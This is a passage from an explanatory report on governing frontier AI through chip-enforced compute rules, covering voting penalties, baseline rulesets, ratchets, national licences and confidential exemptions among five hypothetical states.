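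States would still argue about the size of the penalty for dissenting. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the two countries are identical and agree on it easily, but Rosendorff and Milner expect a country that can absorb shocks to prefer a higher penalty than one whose industries strongly influence its government. Leaving 40,000 chips idle for six weeks could be little trouble for a state with five million, but it would take away most of the capacity of a state with 50,000. Setting the penalty as a share of each state's chips might seem fairer, though it would depend on states registering their chips honestly.

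The exemption also creates new ways to cheat. Chips in one data centre cannot detect whether the government has signed a second exemption for another, so they depend on the inspectorate's records. If a state blocked appointments to the inspectorate, nobody could use an exemption. Approving requests automatically after ten days without a reply would not help, because operators could block a refusal from reaching the chips.

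### A minimum that no vote can remove

A baseline ruleset, which chips would fall back on when their rules expired, would limit what a state could lose, because no later vote could cancel the permissions it contained. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights.

The first permission would cover any computation on a small enough cluster. The guarantee processors would check how many chips were working together and how much data could leave the cluster, to stop operators from joining many small clusters into a large one. Aarne and Petrie would set the limit near the amount of computing that criminals could get from consumer chips anyway. The second permission would cover particular workloads on clusters of any size, such as running a model that the authorities had signed as safe.

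The fifth state could then refuse to load the lower training cap and still keep its banks and hospitals running, though its developers would have to stop training frontier models.

This protection is hard to build because it is permanent. If engineers found a flaw in the baseline, they could not force owners to install a repair, and approvers could not withdraw a signature from a model that later turned out to be dangerous. The design would also have to prevent any one state from approving its own models, since that could undermine the common rules. The level of the baseline is also hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline would leave the agreement with little to govern, while a meagre one would hardly differ from lockdown.

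Small clusters might also be combined to run larger AI systems than the designers expected. A developer can build a system from several separately trained networks, called experts, and send each question to the most suitable one. The experts exchange so little data that a chip might be unable to detect that it was running part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect this to weaken limits on size without making them useless, since a system made of smaller experts performs worse.

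### Limits on future rules

States might accept majority voting more readily if the chips rejected certain kinds of update regardless of the vote. Some limits would be simple to program. For instance, a permanent part of the firmware could reject any training cap below 10²⁴ FLOP by comparing two numbers.

The limits that states would most want are much harder to write. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rules that favour or harm particular states. An update aimed at one type of chip could get round such a ban without naming a country. A chip also cannot reliably work out the effects of an arbitrary new program by reading it, because no general method can do this for every program, a result known as Rice's theorem. Designers could restrict updates to filling in numbers on a fixed form, which a chip could check, but the approvers could then never add a new kind of rule.

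Numerical guarantees can also become dangerous as training methods improve, because a limit that once protected harmless research might come to protect something the states badly need to stop.

A stronger limit is a ratchet, under which updates can only loosen restrictions. It needs almost no special programming, because if updates are voluntary, owners will install only those that give them more freedom. Nobody then has to fear a harsher rule later. But the vote that lowered the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP would have no effect in the fifth state, or anywhere else that operators preferred the old rules. Engineers also could not make owners install a fix for a rule that failed to block what it should.

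Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a world that had just suffered a major AI accident. States would pause frontier research and start with chips that blocked every large computation, then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. The first such chips would go to data centres that only ran approved models, and researchers would move to them gradually. Owners would have some reason to accept later safeguards, because research chips could block the transfer of advanced models to any device without those safeguards. A dissenting state would be safe from new restrictions, but it would first have to accept very severe ones.

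### Enforcing a few limits and judging the rest

Another approach is to automate fewer decisions. The five states might let anyone train up to 10²⁵ FLOP, have the chips block every run above 10²⁷, and require a signed licence for runs in between. Each government would license its own developers after looking at their safety tests. A government that thought the rules too strict could grant more licences, and the others could argue with it, but it could not allow runs above 10²⁷ without their signatures.

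Trade agreements already divide discretion in roughly this way. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a system in which governments choose any tariff below an agreed ceiling but must prove special circumstances to exceed it. Proof takes resources, so it makes sense to require it only for the larger departures.

Several existing proposals for AI also combine technical controls with human judgement. Of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four require official approval before training, and two of those also include on-site inspectors and kill switches. One of the two is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which relies heavily on physical custody of chips. Governments would have 120 days to register their large groups of chips with a treaty body, and would have to notify it 14 days before moving any of them.

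Licences for individual devices could help with honest mistakes. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government that lost track of some chips could prove it was denying those chips licences, which would reassure other governments without an accusation of cheating. But the same power would let a government switch off the chips of a company or university it disliked, which is harder to do under a common ruleset.

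Petrie and colleagues also describe a system with no votes. Each state would irrevocably commit its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, on condition that the others did the same. Rivals who distrusted each other could start with a fraction of their chips and take turns adding more. If they promised to renew well before the deadline, a missed renewal would be an early sign that a state meant to leave. Because each state could decline any proposed rule, none would be outvoted, but the group could not bind a reluctant member.

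### Can an exemption be secret?

The main objection to all these mechanisms is that somebody has to write them down beforehand and use them openly. A ministry can improvise quiet noncompliance when trouble comes and deny it afterwards, without needing a clause that allows it. A prime minister who formally requests an exemption tells voters that the country lost a vote and needs permission to depart from the result. In the hospital example, a public request might even tell attackers where to look.

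The need for foresight is the easier half to answer, because the exemption above doesn't depend on why the state wants a larger run. The chips check only the run's size, location and timing, so the exemption would cover emergencies that nobody had imagined, as long as the state needed extra training. It would not help with an unexpected problem in another rule, such as a ban on a training method that turned out to be essential for a safety repair.

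Confidential procedures could hide some details of an exemption. A state could publish only a hash of the exemption file, which reveals nothing about the contents, and release the file a year later so that others could check it against the hash. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar delay before regulators can read a developer's logs. The chips could report the total computation done under all states' exemptions without identifying the states that did it. With only five states, however, the others might guess which ones were responsible.

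The more an exemption conceals, the harder it is to tell apart from cheating. Inspectors who found a run above the cap could no longer be sure it was a violation, because the state might claim to have a secret exemption. A government can prove that it signed one exemption by showing the signature, but proving that it had not signed a second would be much harder. Petrie and Aarne think that second proof would probably require evidence from every device that held the government's key. The check would fail if a copy of the key existed outside those devices.

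States could reduce this risk by telling each other how much computing they use but not what it is for. All five governments would learn at once that the fifth state was using 40,000 chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors would watch the site, but nobody outside the country would hear about the hospitals. The public might learn of the run only a year later. This would give a government some political protection at home without letting it secretly exceed its allowance, though five governments and an inspectorate would have to keep the run secret from the public. There would still be a signed record that might leak before an election, whereas an understaffed ministry leaves no such record. A government that needed more than its allowance would also have to ask its rivals for signatures, and they could demand concessions in return.
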